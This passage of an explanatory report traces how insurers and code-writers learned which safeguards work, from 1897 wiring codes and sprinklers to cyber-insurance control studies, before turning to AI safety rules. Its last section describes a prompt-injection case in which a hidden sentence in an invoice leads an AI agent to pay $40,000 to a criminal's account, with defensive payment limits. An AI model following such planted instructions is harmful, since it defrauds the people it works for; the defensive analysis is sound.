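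Alfred Stone, an architect, asked whether heat might damage the insulation. Kennelly knew of no danger at temperatures that a hand could bear. But the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*, which came out of the conference in 1897, allowed less current in rubber-covered wire because heat gradually spoils rubber. The limit for the No. 0000 wire was 210 amperes with rubber insulation and 312 with a weatherproof covering. Indoors, weatherproof wire was for open wiring in dry places, where the air could cool it.

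The fuse enforces the limit. It contains a strip of metal that melts and breaks the circuit when the current is too high. The 1897 code linked the fuse to the wire in three steps, shown here for the No. 0000 wire with rubber insulation:

1. The wire may carry 210 amperes.
2. The fuse's rating may not exceed the wire's limit, so it can be at most 210 amperes.
3. The maker stamps the fuse with about 80 percent of the highest current it can carry indefinitely, so a 210-ampere fuse melts at a little over 262 amperes.

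By Kennelly's figures, 262 amperes would heat the wire by about 22°C, so on a 30°C day it would reach 52°C, just above what a hand can bear. An earlier rule had required the fuse to melt before the current exceeded the wire's safe limit. Charles Scott of Westinghouse pointed out that this rule might limit the normal current to about half of what the wire could safely carry.

A fuse melts only when the current is too high, so it does not protect against some hazards. If a loose joint has a resistance of 1 ohm, a current of 10 amperes produces 100 watts of heat there, and the fuse does not melt because the current is normal. The code therefore required electricians to make each joint secure before soldering it. It also had a performance rule for leakage, which required the insulation of the smallest installations to have a resistance of at least 4 million ohms.

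Kennelly's measurements showed how hot the wires got, but not how many fires each limit would prevent. The best field record comes from Atkinson, whose company set wiring rules soon after the first arc-light fires. By 1900 the company had had no considerable loss that it could attribute to electricity, although Atkinson thought it insured more electrical hazard than almost any other company. But its members were unusually careful factory owners, so the rules may not be the only reason.

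### From competing codes to a national one

Insurers and lighting companies first tried to agree on a code in 1890. At a meeting in Cape May, New Jersey, they set up a joint bureau, and a committee completed a code that most insurers accepted. But the bureau's president never called another meeting, and the insurers kept changing the rules without the lighting companies.

Rule changes cost the companies money. C. H. Wilmerding, president of their trade association, told the 1896 conference that inspectors often advised companies to throw out large stocks of material that no longer met the rules. He wanted lasting rules, but also a standing committee to revise them, since nobody could write a rule that would hold for twenty years.

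The delegates also had to decide how much power to give manufacturers, who knew the equipment but would profit from rules that favoured their products. They recommended that manufacturers take part in everything except votes on the rules. Greene signed this recommendation although he worked for General Electric. Insurers held three of the seven seats on the drafting committee, and the others went to electrical engineers, architects, street railways and the lighting companies' association. Greene said that none of these groups produced electricity or apparatus commercially, which is hard to reconcile with the lighting companies' seat.

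According to PASS, the committee sent its draft to more than 1,200 people and organisations in the United States and Europe. The National Board of Fire Underwriters then replaced its own rules with the resulting ones.

Enforcement varied by place. Pittsburgh used city ordinances, and Massachusetts required each city to appoint an inspector of wires. William Brophy, who had inspected wiring in Boston, said his trouble came from untrained people who did cheap work and hid it from the inspectors, not from legitimate electricians.

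The code changed often. The 1920 edition was the thirteenth, according to *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019) from NEMA, the electrical manufacturers' association, so new editions had come out about every two years on average. The code is now revised every three years, according to IEEE's *National electric code*.

### Testing a product once for every inspector

The 1897 code still used "approved" throughout, but by then a laboratory could help decide what that meant. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, had inspected the installations at Chicago's 1893 world's fair. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* reports that the fair had no major electrical fire, but one fair isn't enough to tell how many fires the inspections prevented.

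Merrill then opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station. Brady (2023), in *129 Years*, says its equipment cost $350 and dates its first test report to 24 March 1894. The report covered a non-combustible insulating material, according to Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between UL Then and Now*. The laboratory began as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau and later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

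Its method, type testing, judges a whole product line from a few samples. Under the code's rule for portable cables on ships, for example, the tester kept the cable under water at 70°F for a week, applied a voltage for three minutes and measured the insulation's resistance. The cable passed if the resistance was at least 1 million ohms for a mile of cable.

An inspector in a half-finished building could not repeat that test but could check whether the product was on a list. The 1897 code named about 30 rubber-covered wires by brand and listed insulating materials such as glass, porcelain and slate. Under that code, anyone who wanted to add a material was to send it for testing before putting it on sale. Under an 1899 supplement to the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*, electricians were not to use fittings that were not on its list.

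A maker could pass the test with good samples and then sell wire with thinner rubber. So UL also came to inspect factories and check that current production still matched the samples.

Insurers paid for the early work. The encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* names the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association as the laboratory's backers. Merrill also represented the National Board of Fire Underwriters at the 1896 conference, so the laboratory had close ties to insurers and was independent mainly of manufacturers. The factory mutuals had their own laboratory, whose experts could not have any outside interest in the products they tested.

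Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) discusses this history as part of an argument about who should pay the bodies that check AI developers. Weil thinks UL's arrangement still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could harm, so they want honest tests. That is only part of the explanation, since a fire can spread to the neighbours and few buyers can judge a wire's insulation. The lists also gave the laboratory power over manufacturers, who would struggle to sell fittings that inspectors rejected. Insurers had a reason to stop relying on the laboratory if the products it passed kept causing fires.

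### Pricing a building defect by defect

Schedule rating uses an inspection to set the price of insurance. The insurer starts from a base rate, adds a charge for each defect and subtracts a credit for each protection. For example, a brick warehouse might have a base rate of 50 cents a year per $100 of cover. An open lift shaft would add 10 cents, unsafe wiring would add 5, and sprinklers would then reduce the total by 40 percent, to 39 cents. The owner would pay $390 a year for $100,000 of cover, and enclosing the shaft would save $60 of that.

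*Fire Insurance Ratemaking* treats two American schedules as landmarks. F. C. Moore introduced the Universal Mercantile Schedule in 1893, and A. F. Dean later wrote the *Analytic System for the Measurement of Relative Fire Hazard*. Nobody set up a system for maintaining Moore's schedule in its original form, so each state adapted it to local needs.

To set such charges from statistics, an insurer would have needed to know how much each defect added to losses. Atkinson's records show that even his company, a careful insurer, was far from knowing this. Its first rates, in 1850, were probably three quarters of what older insurers charged for the same property. Before 1878 it had no tables of past losses and relied on what two officers remembered about each mill to set prices.

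In 1879 Atkinson's company sorted its risks into ten classes. Losses had come to more than 60 percent of premiums in one class and only 10 percent in another, so the company had been charging some members far too little compared with others. It raised rates and required better protection where losses were heavy. But only three classes contained enough properties to support a rule, and in the others one large fire could distort the average for years. With so little data on whole classes, the company had little hope of measuring the effect of one lift shaft. Atkinson thought statistics were a necessary guide, but warned that an insurer who followed them alone would fail.

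Judgement remained part of setting fire insurance rates for a long time. *Ratemaking for Fire Insurance*, written after 1949, still lists "the important element of informed judgment" among what rates should reflect. By then insurers also had better statistics. In 1946 the state insurance commissioners had adopted a common plan that divided fire risks into 115 kinds of occupancy.

Such statistics can correct the overall level of premiums while leaving individual charges wrong. Suppose a schedule adds 10 cents for each of two equally common defects, but one adds 18 cents of losses and the other adds 2. Total premiums would still match total losses, so the insurer would not notice the errors. Owners would have too little reason to repair the dangerous defect and too much to repair the minor one.

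### Sprinklers before and after the evidence

An automatic sprinkler releases water from a pipe near the ceiling when heat melts a piece of solder. A few factory owners had already installed sprinklers by 1880, when Atkinson decided his company should require them. Some of his colleagues doubted they would work, and two opposed them outright. They feared fire would spread through a room of spinning machines before the sprinklers opened.

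Atkinson had no loss statistics to answer them with, only the experience of those few owners and his conviction that the mutuals would fail unless they controlled the risk from ever larger factories. He made sprinklers a policy condition, "cost what it might". More than half of the work took ten years, and the rest took another ten. Sprinklers eventually settled the argument by holding a fire in a spinning room to a very moderate loss.

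The first version of the sprinkler requirement covered rooms where workers handled loose cotton or wool, but not weaving rooms or engine rooms. In one mill, the wooden casing around a steam engine's cylinder caught fire after long contact with the hot metal. The fire destroyed the mill and caused the largest single loss the factory mutuals had ever suffered. The owners had already agreed to extend the sprinklers to the engine room and would have finished within six weeks. Atkinson's later rule was to put a sprinkler wherever one would fit, especially where a fire seemed impossible.

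In 1900 he estimated what sprinklers were worth. Over fifty years, his company's losses had averaged 16.5 cents a year per $100 insured. He reviewed the large fires, judged which ones sprinklers would have stopped, and concluded that future losses should average 10 cents or less. Sprinklers cost about $1 per $100 of value protected. If they accounted for the whole saving of 6.5 cents a year, they would pay for themselves through smaller fire losses in about 15 years, ignoring interest and the cost of lost production.

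This was Atkinson's expert estimate of what would have happened, and he had championed sprinklers. He did not compare similar mills with and without them. Since 1878 the company had also stopped insuring its worst risks, begun quarterly inspections and persuaded mills to use safer oils, lanterns and roofs, so even a steep fall in losses would not have shown how much sprinklers contributed. Insurers made separate figures possible with a statistical plan that put sprinklered property in its own group. The plan took effect in 1947, 67 years after Atkinson had made sprinklers a condition of cover.

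### How insurers discovered their mistakes

Fires showed that some early requirements were wrong. Atkinson visited a printing office whose lease allowed only iron doors in the opening to the next building. He warned that an iron door would warp in a fire, and soon afterwards one did and let the fire through. The lease was precise enough for any inspector to enforce, but the iron doors it required resisted heat less well than wooden doors covered in tin. A tin-covered door in the same building had charred only a quarter of an inch deep, although it fell when its unprotected wooden frame burned away.

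The factory mutuals also learned from loss records that mills standing close together lost less than isolated ones, since they had more water and could help each other. Many people had thought such mills were especially dangerous because fire could spread between them. The rooms where machines opened and cleaned raw cotton also lost less, relative to their value, than the main mills, because owners protected them so heavily. Insurers had refused to cover these rooms.

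The insurers could also investigate what caused fires. When Atkinson's company tabulated its past fires, broken lanterns stood out as a cause, and inspectors could not find one safe lantern in use in the mills it insured. The company worked with a manufacturer for five years to develop a better one. After that, it had no considerable loss that it could reasonably blame on a faulty lantern.

The insurer could learn this way only because it had many fires that it could survive. It recorded 1,927 in fifty years, and 1,623 of them cost it less than $1,000 each. About 130 larger fires caused more than four fifths of its losses, but the company learned most about causes from the common, smaller ones.

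City insurers faced a more extreme version of the problem. Years could pass without a fire that destroyed a whole district, so low premiums looked adequate until one came. Atkinson once asked the president of a prosperous Boston company whether it insured cotton mills. The president said it would insure them "to burn up at a very low rate", but not against loss by fire at any rate. The great Boston fire later ruined the company.

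## How an insurer learns whether a safeguard reduces claims

Atkinson's factory mutual could learn from 1,927 fires over fifty years. The insurer of a new technology has to set prices with far fewer claims, and the hazard may change before it has enough. Cyber insurance is the best recent test of how insurers handle this problem. Researchers have compared cyber claims with customers' security measures, which the industry calls controls.

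### Combining claims with a prior estimate

A policy's expected annual claims cost is the expected number of claims a year (frequency) multiplied by the average cost of a claim (severity). A safeguard can reduce either one. A stronger login makes break-ins rarer, and good backups reduce the cost of recovering from some of them.

*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) draws on a data set of more than 12,000 cyber incidents. Information firms each had about 0.015 data breaches a year, with a median loss of $170,000. An insurer that multiplied the two and charged $2,550 a year would probably lose money, because a few huge breaches can pull the average loss far above the median. If 99 breaches cost $170,000 each and one costs $50 million, the average is about $668,000 and the expected cost per firm is about $10,000 a year.

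To set a premium credit for a safeguard, the insurer can combine its own claims with an estimate from elsewhere:

credit = *Z* × observed reduction + (1 − *Z*) × prior estimate

The observed reduction is how much lower claims costs are for customers with the safeguard than for similar customers without it. The prior estimate is the reduction the insurer would expect without its own claims data, based for example on engineering tests. *Z* is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the insurer gives to its claims data.

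A classical actuarial rule gives claims data full weight once there are 1,082 claims. If an insurer expects *n* claims, there is about a 90 percent chance that the actual number will be within 1.645 × √*n* of *n*. The rule requires this margin to be no more than 5 percent of *n*, so *n* must be at least (1.645 / 0.05)², or about 1,082. With fewer claims, the weight *Z* is √(number of claims / 1,082), so five claims get a weight of about 0.07.

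Suppose customers with a safeguard have 30 percent lower claims costs. The table shows the credit this would earn in two cases, one where the insurer had no reason to expect a reduction and one where engineering evidence supported a prior estimate of 25 percent.

| Claims | *Z* | Credit with a prior of 0 | Credit with a prior of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 2% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 9% | 27% |
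| 500 | 0.68 | 20% | 28% |
| 1,082 | 1.00 | 30% | 30% |

With only five claims, the credit depends almost entirely on the insurer's prior, its estimate of the safeguard's effect before seeing any claims. For a customer with expected claims of $20,000 a year, the credit is about $400 without engineering evidence and about $5,100 with it.

Codified engineering can supply this prior. A boiler insurer could calculate how much stronger one riveted joint was than another before either had failed. That gave the insurer reason to require the stronger joint, even though the calculation couldn't predict how many explosions it would prevent. An insurer without such engineering theory has to set its prior near zero or guess.

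An insurer's wrong initial estimate can affect the credit it gives for hundreds of claims. If the safeguard does nothing and the claims show no reduction, an insurer that initially estimated a 25 percent reduction would still give a credit of 23 percent after five claims, 17 percent after 100 and 8 percent after 500.

The formula is a simplification. The 1,082 standard is for estimating how often one group claims, and comparing two groups is harder because chance affects both. The standard also ignores differences in the size of claims. If the standard deviation of claim size is three times the average, the number of claims needed for full weight rises tenfold, to about 10,820. The formula also gives the prior the same weight whether it comes from a large trial or a hunch, although an insurer should trust the trial more.

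### How many policies a comparison takes

Suppose that a safeguard reduces the share of customers who claim each year from 1 percent to 0.7 percent. The insurer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this, and a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference if the safeguard does nothing. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two claim rates, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

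policy-years, where a policy-year is one policy in force for one year. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. With these numbers, *n* is about 14,700, and the insurer would expect 147 claims in the group without the safeguard and 103 in the group with it.

An insurer with 2,000 customers, half of whom had the safeguard, would need nearly 15 years to collect this much data. Ten such insurers could collect it in about 18 months if they pooled their records. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the major cyber insurers did not form a data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, until 2021.

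The rarer the claim, the more data an insurer needs. If the safeguard reduced the yearly rate from 0.1 percent to 0.07 percent, the insurer would need about 148,000 policy-years in each group. A single insurer is unlikely to learn much from its own claims about a hazard that bankrupts a customer once in several thousand policy-years.

The calculation also assumes that half of the customers lack the safeguard. If only 4 percent lack it, the insurer needs about 222,000 policy-years in total to detect the fall from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, compared with 29,400 when half lack it. An insurer that makes a safeguard a policy condition therefore loses most of its ability to measure the effect. It could avoid this by first introducing the condition for randomly chosen customers and comparing their claims with those of customers not yet subject to it.

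### Why cyber insurers learned slowly

Cyber insurance grew out of data breach laws. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal information, and people whose data had leaked began to sue. Insurers offered to cover the costs. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 survey in which legal costs averaged $1.07 million per breached firm, compared with $170,000 for notifying the people affected.

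Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, recount that the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in 2012 to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The hope was that insurers would learn from their claims which security controls worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted those controls. Insurers could also revise their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that none of this happened to a useful extent, even though the market grew.

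Companies had to report breaches of personal data but could usually keep other attacks secret, which made it harder for insurers to learn which safeguards worked. Insurers eventually built up their own claims records, but these often lacked the information needed to judge safeguards. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of an incident. These lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the people suing the customer could use that record in court.

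Such gaps can make claims almost useless for setting a credit. An insurer might have 10,000 customers, half of whom have a safeguard, and receive 100 claims. Its files show that 25 of the claimants had the safeguard and 35 did not, but don't record whether the other 40 did. If none of those 40 had it, customers with the safeguard claimed a third as often as the rest, but if all 40 had it, they claimed almost twice as often.

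The insurers' questionnaires were another weak source of information. A company can truthfully answer that it uses encryption even if it has set the encryption up badly. Some questions have no good answer. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) gives the example of annual spending on IT security, which many companies can't separate from their single IT budget. Schwarcz and Wolff say many insurers kept using questionnaires because a more thorough inspection might have sent customers to a competitor.

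According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers set most cyber premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A company that improves its security pays about the same as before, so the premium gives it little incentive to do so. In fire insurance, by contrast, schedule rating let the owner see how much each defect added to the premium.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author is Trout of AIUC, gives a more favourable account, saying that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security. Both accounts could be true, since an insurer can set a starting price from revenue and industry and then give a discount to customers with excellent security. But a maximum discount is weak evidence of how much a typical company saves by adding one control.

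Basing premiums on revenue is also reasonable because revenue helps predict claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re in which revenue was the best predictor of whether a company would claim. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of their networks, such as fraudulent websites. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. An insurer can therefore get its total premiums roughly right even if it knows very little about how careful each customer is.

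Past claims stopped being a good guide to future ones when ransomware spread. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. The credit formula would not have helped, because it assumes the hazard stays the same. An insurer with 1,082 claims from before 2019 would have given them full weight and set the wrong price.

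### Comparing controls with claims

In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan published *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, one of the first large comparisons of security controls with claims. It matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted both paid claims and incidents that companies reported to their insurers but that caused no insured loss. During the year, 9.6 percent of organisations had a paid claim or reported incident.

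For each control, Marsh McLennan divided the event rate among companies that said they lacked it by the rate among companies that said they had it. A ratio of 2 means companies with the control had half the event rate. The table gives some of the results.

| Control | Companies that said they had it | Ratio | Event rate with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings across all systems ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 | 82% lower |
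| Limits on administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 | 66% lower |
| Advanced security software on computers | 82% | 2.23 | 55% lower |
| A security team that monitors for intrusions | 88% | 2.19 | 54% lower |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within 7 days | 24% | 2.19 | 54% lower |
| Yearly test of staff with fake phishing emails | 89% | 1.76 | 43% lower |
| Target of fixing critical-severity flaws within 7 days | 53% | 1.57 | 36% lower |

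These ratios are too large to use directly as credits, because Marsh McLennan considered each control separately and companies with one control tend to have others. It warns against multiplying the ratios. Multiplying those for the top three controls would imply that a company with all three had 1/36 as many events as a company with none.

The result for hardening depends on the 4 percent of companies that said they lacked it. If the overall event rate of 9.6 percent applies to the same companies, about 45 percent of those without hardening had an event, compared with about 8 percent of those with it. In a sample of 1,000 companies, about 18 of the 40 without hardening would have had an event. Companies that lack such a common safeguard have probably neglected other things too, so hardening may explain only part of the difference.

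The two results for fixing flaws also suggest that general carefulness matters. The target for high-severity flaws had a larger ratio than the target for critical flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. This is probably because companies that aim to fix even the less dangerous flaws within a week are unusually careful in general. Companies also reported only whether they had these targets, so a company could answer yes and still miss them.

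An insurer setting premiums may not need to know whether a control prevents attacks or is merely a sign of a careful company. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment* finds that some measures drawn from a firm's customer reviews help predict its cyber risk. An insurer could charge firms with good reviews less and still make money. But the discount would not make anyone safer, because a firm that improved its reviews to get it would still have the same computer systems. An insurer that wants a discount to reduce harm needs evidence that the control itself prevents losses.

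Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) repeated the exercise with thousands of organisations and again ranked hardening first, followed by security software on computers, monitoring and staff training. Organisations that practised responding to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious cyber event. Each additional 25 percent of computers with the security software was associated with a further 10 percent fall in the likelihood of a breach.

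If companies that install a control more widely have fewer breaches, that is somewhat better evidence that the control works than a simple comparison of companies with and without it. A control that works should help more as a company installs it more widely. But careful companies may also install it more widely, so their carefulness could still explain why they have fewer breaches.

The smaller effects in the 2025 study are hard to measure even with thousands of organisations. At the 9.6 percent event rate of the earlier study, detecting a 13 percent fall with the same error rates as before would require tracking about 8,200 organisations in each group for a year.

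### What eighteen studies agree on

Woods and Seymour gathered 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that compared security measures with real incidents. They excluded purely theoretical work and data from before 2017, apart from some academic studies with data from 2015. The studies contained 128 measurements of how some feature of a company's security related to its incidents. Because the studies measured different things, they looked for measures that repeatedly ranked near the top.

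Reducing the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, came first. Companies can do this by closing unused network connections or removing unnecessary software. Installing security updates quickly came second. In a study by the cyber insurer Coalition, customers with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to file a claim. Those using software its maker no longer updated were 3.69 times as likely to file one.

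At-Bay, another cyber insurer, reported that yearly claim rates also differed by email system, at 0.19 percent for companies that ran their own Microsoft servers, 0.14 percent for those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07 percent for those using Google's. An insurer would need about 34,000 policy-years for each cloud service to detect the difference between them reliably. A difference in claim rates doesn't prove that one product is safer, since different kinds of companies may choose each.

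A study of Israeli firms tested a package of six easy measures, including strong passwords, up-to-date software and encryption. Among firms without the package, 80 percent reported an attack in the past year, compared with 42 percent of firms with it. The study relied on firms' own reports of both their measures and their attacks. An insurer could still use such evidence to reward the whole package without knowing which measures mattered.

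Woods and Seymour acknowledge that none of the 18 studies was a randomised trial and that few had a design that could show cause and effect. Researchers also tended to study what they could easily measure from outside a company, such as its web and mail servers. Woods and Seymour both have ties to Coalition, and most of the evidence came from the insurance industry. But the measures that did best were mainly routine maintenance, which makes it less likely that the results just reflect what companies wanted to sell.

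Results carry more weight when they also make technical sense. Most attackers who break in over the internet need a reachable system with a flaw, which explains why fewer reachable systems and faster updates would help. Like the prior in the credit formula, this explanation makes a modest amount of claims data more convincing than the same data would be for an unexplained pattern, such as one involving customer reviews.

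Tests on hypothetical firms can give an insurer a misleading prior. Woods and Seymour describe an analysis of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic security measures. Researchers drew 200 known flaws at random, found that 137 could affect four hypothetical firms, and concluded that the scheme would at least partly counter 98.5 percent of those 137. But real attackers exploit only about 5 percent of flaws, and they don't choose them at random. The analysis also assumed that firms installed updates on time. An insurer that used 98.5 percent as its prior would have given a large credit for an effect that nobody had measured in a real firm.

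### The case of multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, such as a code from a phone app. Insurers probably ask about MFA more often than any other control, and the evidence on it seems contradictory.

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft business accounts that showed suspicious activity. According to Woods and Seymour, the study found that multifactor authentication (MFA) reduced the risk of an attacker getting into an account by 99 percent. Meyer, Burt and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells MFA, but a study of Google accounts also found large effects. In that study, prompts on a user's device stopped 94 percent of attacks that began with phishing and 76 percent of attacks aimed at a particular person.

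Marsh McLennan found a much smaller effect for whole companies. Those that required MFA for remote logins, for administrators and for their most critical data had an event rate about 31 percent lower than companies without these measures, a ratio of 1.44. Woods and Seymour note that this was the weakest of the eleven controls tested. The separate questions did even worse:

| Where the company requires MFA | Ratio |
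|---|---|
| All remote logins | 1.25 |
| All administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| The most critical data and systems | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.44 |

A ratio below 1 means that companies with the control had more events than companies without it. The ratio for administrator MFA may be below 1 because larger companies and more tempting targets are more likely to install it, or because of chance. MFA is unlikely to attract attackers. Marsh McLennan treats these ratios as showing no discernible effect.

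Both results could be right because they measure different things. Suppose 40 percent of a company's incidents begin with a stolen login, and MFA protects 80 percent of its accounts and stops 99 percent of attacks on those accounts. MFA would then prevent 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.99, or about 32 percent, of all incidents. It would prevent fewer if attackers looked for the accounts without MFA.

Inaccurate answers could also hide part of a control's effect. Suppose a control halves the event rate from 10 percent to 5 percent, but half of the companies that claim to have it have not installed it. The event rate among companies answering yes would be 7.5 percent, so the control would appear to prevent only a quarter of events. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Scott Stransky, who leads Marsh McLennan's cyber research, saying that many companies install MFA on some systems "so that they can rightfully say they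 have MFA". An insurer that gives a credit for a yes answer encourages more companies to do this.

An insurer that used the 99 percent figure as its prior for a company would make an expensive mistake. With five claims and an observed reduction of 31 percent, the formula would give a credit of about 94 percent. The evidence for the 99 percent figure is fairly good, but it covers accounts, and the insurer pays for incidents at companies.

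Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that MFA has since become so common that having it hardly distinguishes one company from another. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) describes a similar change for other basic controls, saying that companies now differ in how well they install and maintain them. Marsh's 2025 study found that companies with phishing-resistant MFA were 9 percent less likely to have a breach than companies with other kinds. At the earlier study's event rate, an insurer would need about 17,500 organisations in each group to detect that difference reliably.

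### Trout's reply

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues, in response to Schwarcz and Wolff, that cyber insurers have started to overcome these problems. Trout works for AIUC, which has an interest in the success of AI insurance, but he did the underlying research before joining and without its funding.

He points out that insurers no longer rely only on yearly questionnaires. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously and get information from the companies that host the customers' data. The control studies support this part of his reply. Reachable systems and missing updates are the two best predictors of incidents, and a scan can often detect both from outside. It can also show when a company's questionnaire answers are out of date.

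But Woods and Seymour explain that scans give good data about only part of a network, while questionnaires give poorer data about all of it. Outside scans can check some controls well, but they usually can't show whether staff have too many administrator rights or whether anyone is watching for intruders. To check those, the insurer needs access to internal systems or help from a cloud provider.

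Trout also argues that insurers' agreement on certain requirements, such as MFA and security software on computers, shows that lasting protections exist. This agreement is weaker evidence than he suggests, because insurers had chosen sensible controls without knowing which mattered most. Marsh McLennan reports that before its 2023 study, most insurers named security software on computers, MFA and limits on administrator rights as the three top controls. Two of these did well in the study, but MFA did poorly and hardening beat all three.

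Trout and his co-authors concede in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the agreement came late. Insurers had little power to insist on controls while they were competing for customers, and the co-authors suggest that ransomware losses could have been lower if MFA had spread earlier.

Finally, Trout argues that cyber insurance is profitable overall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that claims took only 32.4 percent of premiums in 2017, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks that year caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion, respectively. Trout attributes the high losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which few insurers had foreseen, and notes that claims later fell as a share of premiums.

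The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because Marsh McLennan dates the rise in ransomware attacks to 2019. The recovery also doesn't show that customers became more secure, because higher prices alone can lower an insurer's loss ratio. An insurer that collects $100 million and pays $70 million in claims has a loss ratio of 70 percent. If it doubles its prices and nothing else changes, the ratio falls to 35 percent. A ratio below 40 percent can mean that the insurer is charging too much, according to Trout's own guide.

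Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude measures such as revenue may be enough to keep insurers solvent. Trout accepts that insurers who base premiums only on such measures lose an important way to reward care. He adds that such premiums still rise as a company grows, which could discourage it from expanding a risky activity too fast. The two sides therefore agree more about pricing than their conclusions suggest, and disagree mainly about how much insurers can achieve by other means.

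### What the control studies settle

The studies resolve some of Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about whether anyone knows which controls work. For reachable systems and security updates, several studies using different data reach similar results, and there is a good technical explanation for them. An insurer can reasonably give some credit for these, although how much is uncertain. Most other controls have only one or two studies, whose ratios probably reflect both the control's effect and how careful the company is.

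The evidence on questionnaires supports Schwarcz and Wolff. MFA makes a large difference to accounts but a much smaller one to companies that say they use it. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company carries out a control matters more than whether it has one, so requiring specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. But a requirement may still reduce risk if it also specifies how to install the control and someone checks that this was done, as with the boiler and wiring codes.

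The studies don't show whether insurers made their customers safer. Woods and Seymour point out that the insurance industry produced most of the evidence but did not test the effect of insurance itself. Comparing companies with and without MFA can't show whether a premium credit or policy condition led any of them to install it.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* offers two pieces of evidence that insurers help prevent losses. One is that some cyber insurers do far better than others. The quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios paid out 29 percent of premiums on average, and the gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware losses were rising. The report takes this as a sign that good insurers prevent losses as well as pricing them accurately. But the best insurers could also have charged more, chosen safer customers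 or been lucky. Sorting insurers by their results would produce some gap even if they were all equally good, and a year with more large losses would tend to widen it.

The other is a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years among insured companies and by about 250 percent across the economy. This comes closer to settling the dispute because it measures insured companies' losses rather than insurers' profits. But, as with boilers, careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance, and insurers may turn away the worst risks. A better test would follow similar companies before and after an insurer offered a randomly chosen group of them a credit for a control. It would record how many installed the control properly and how many later had an incident.

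## What the written rules for AI safety require

AI already has many written safety rules. They include a certification standard for AI agents, an international management standard, a US government framework, a European code, the safety policies of frontier developers, and laws in three American states. Nearly all are process rules, which specify steps for an organisation to take but leave it to decide how strong its safeguards must be. The few rules that require a system to have a specific measurable property come mostly from ordinary computer security.

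### How a false invoice can fool an agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. A criminal emails the company a $40,000 invoice that seems to come from a regular supplier. The invoice also contains a sentence, in white type on a white background, telling the agent that the finance director has approved the payment and that the supplier has a new bank account. A person wouldn't see the sentence, but the agent reads it and pays.

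Engineers call this attack prompt injection. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The agent's software extracts the invoice's text, including the hidden sentence, and passes it to the model.
2. The model treats the hidden sentence as an instruction and follows it.
3. The model makes a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something. Here it asks for $40,000 to go to the new account.
4. The payment software sends the money.

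A rule could require a safeguard at any step. At the first step, a filter could search documents for hidden instructions. At the last, the payment software could refuse payments above a limit, or wait for a person to approve any new bank account. A precise rule is easier to write for the payment software, because its behaviour does not depend on how the model interprets a sentence.

A payment limit also gives an insurer something to calculate:

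largest loss = limit per payment × payments per day × days until someone notices

If the agent can make 10 payments a day of up to $5,000 each and someone checks the accounts weekly, the company can lose at most $350,000 between checks. Lowering the limit to $1,000 and checking daily reduces that to $10,000. The calculation holds only if the agent cannot change the limit or pay by another route. An auditor could look up or measure every number in it, much as an inspector does for a boiler.

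### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 deals with the false invoice more directly than the other texts do. AIUC develops the standard with the help of a consortium that includes Salesforce and JP Morgan, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author is also a member. The standard binds only companies that want the certificate or AIUC's insurance.

The July 2026 release accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. It has 51 requirements in force. Under most of them, AIUC lists measures a company should take and others it may add. Several apply to the invoice:

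| Stage | What the company should do | Kind of rule |
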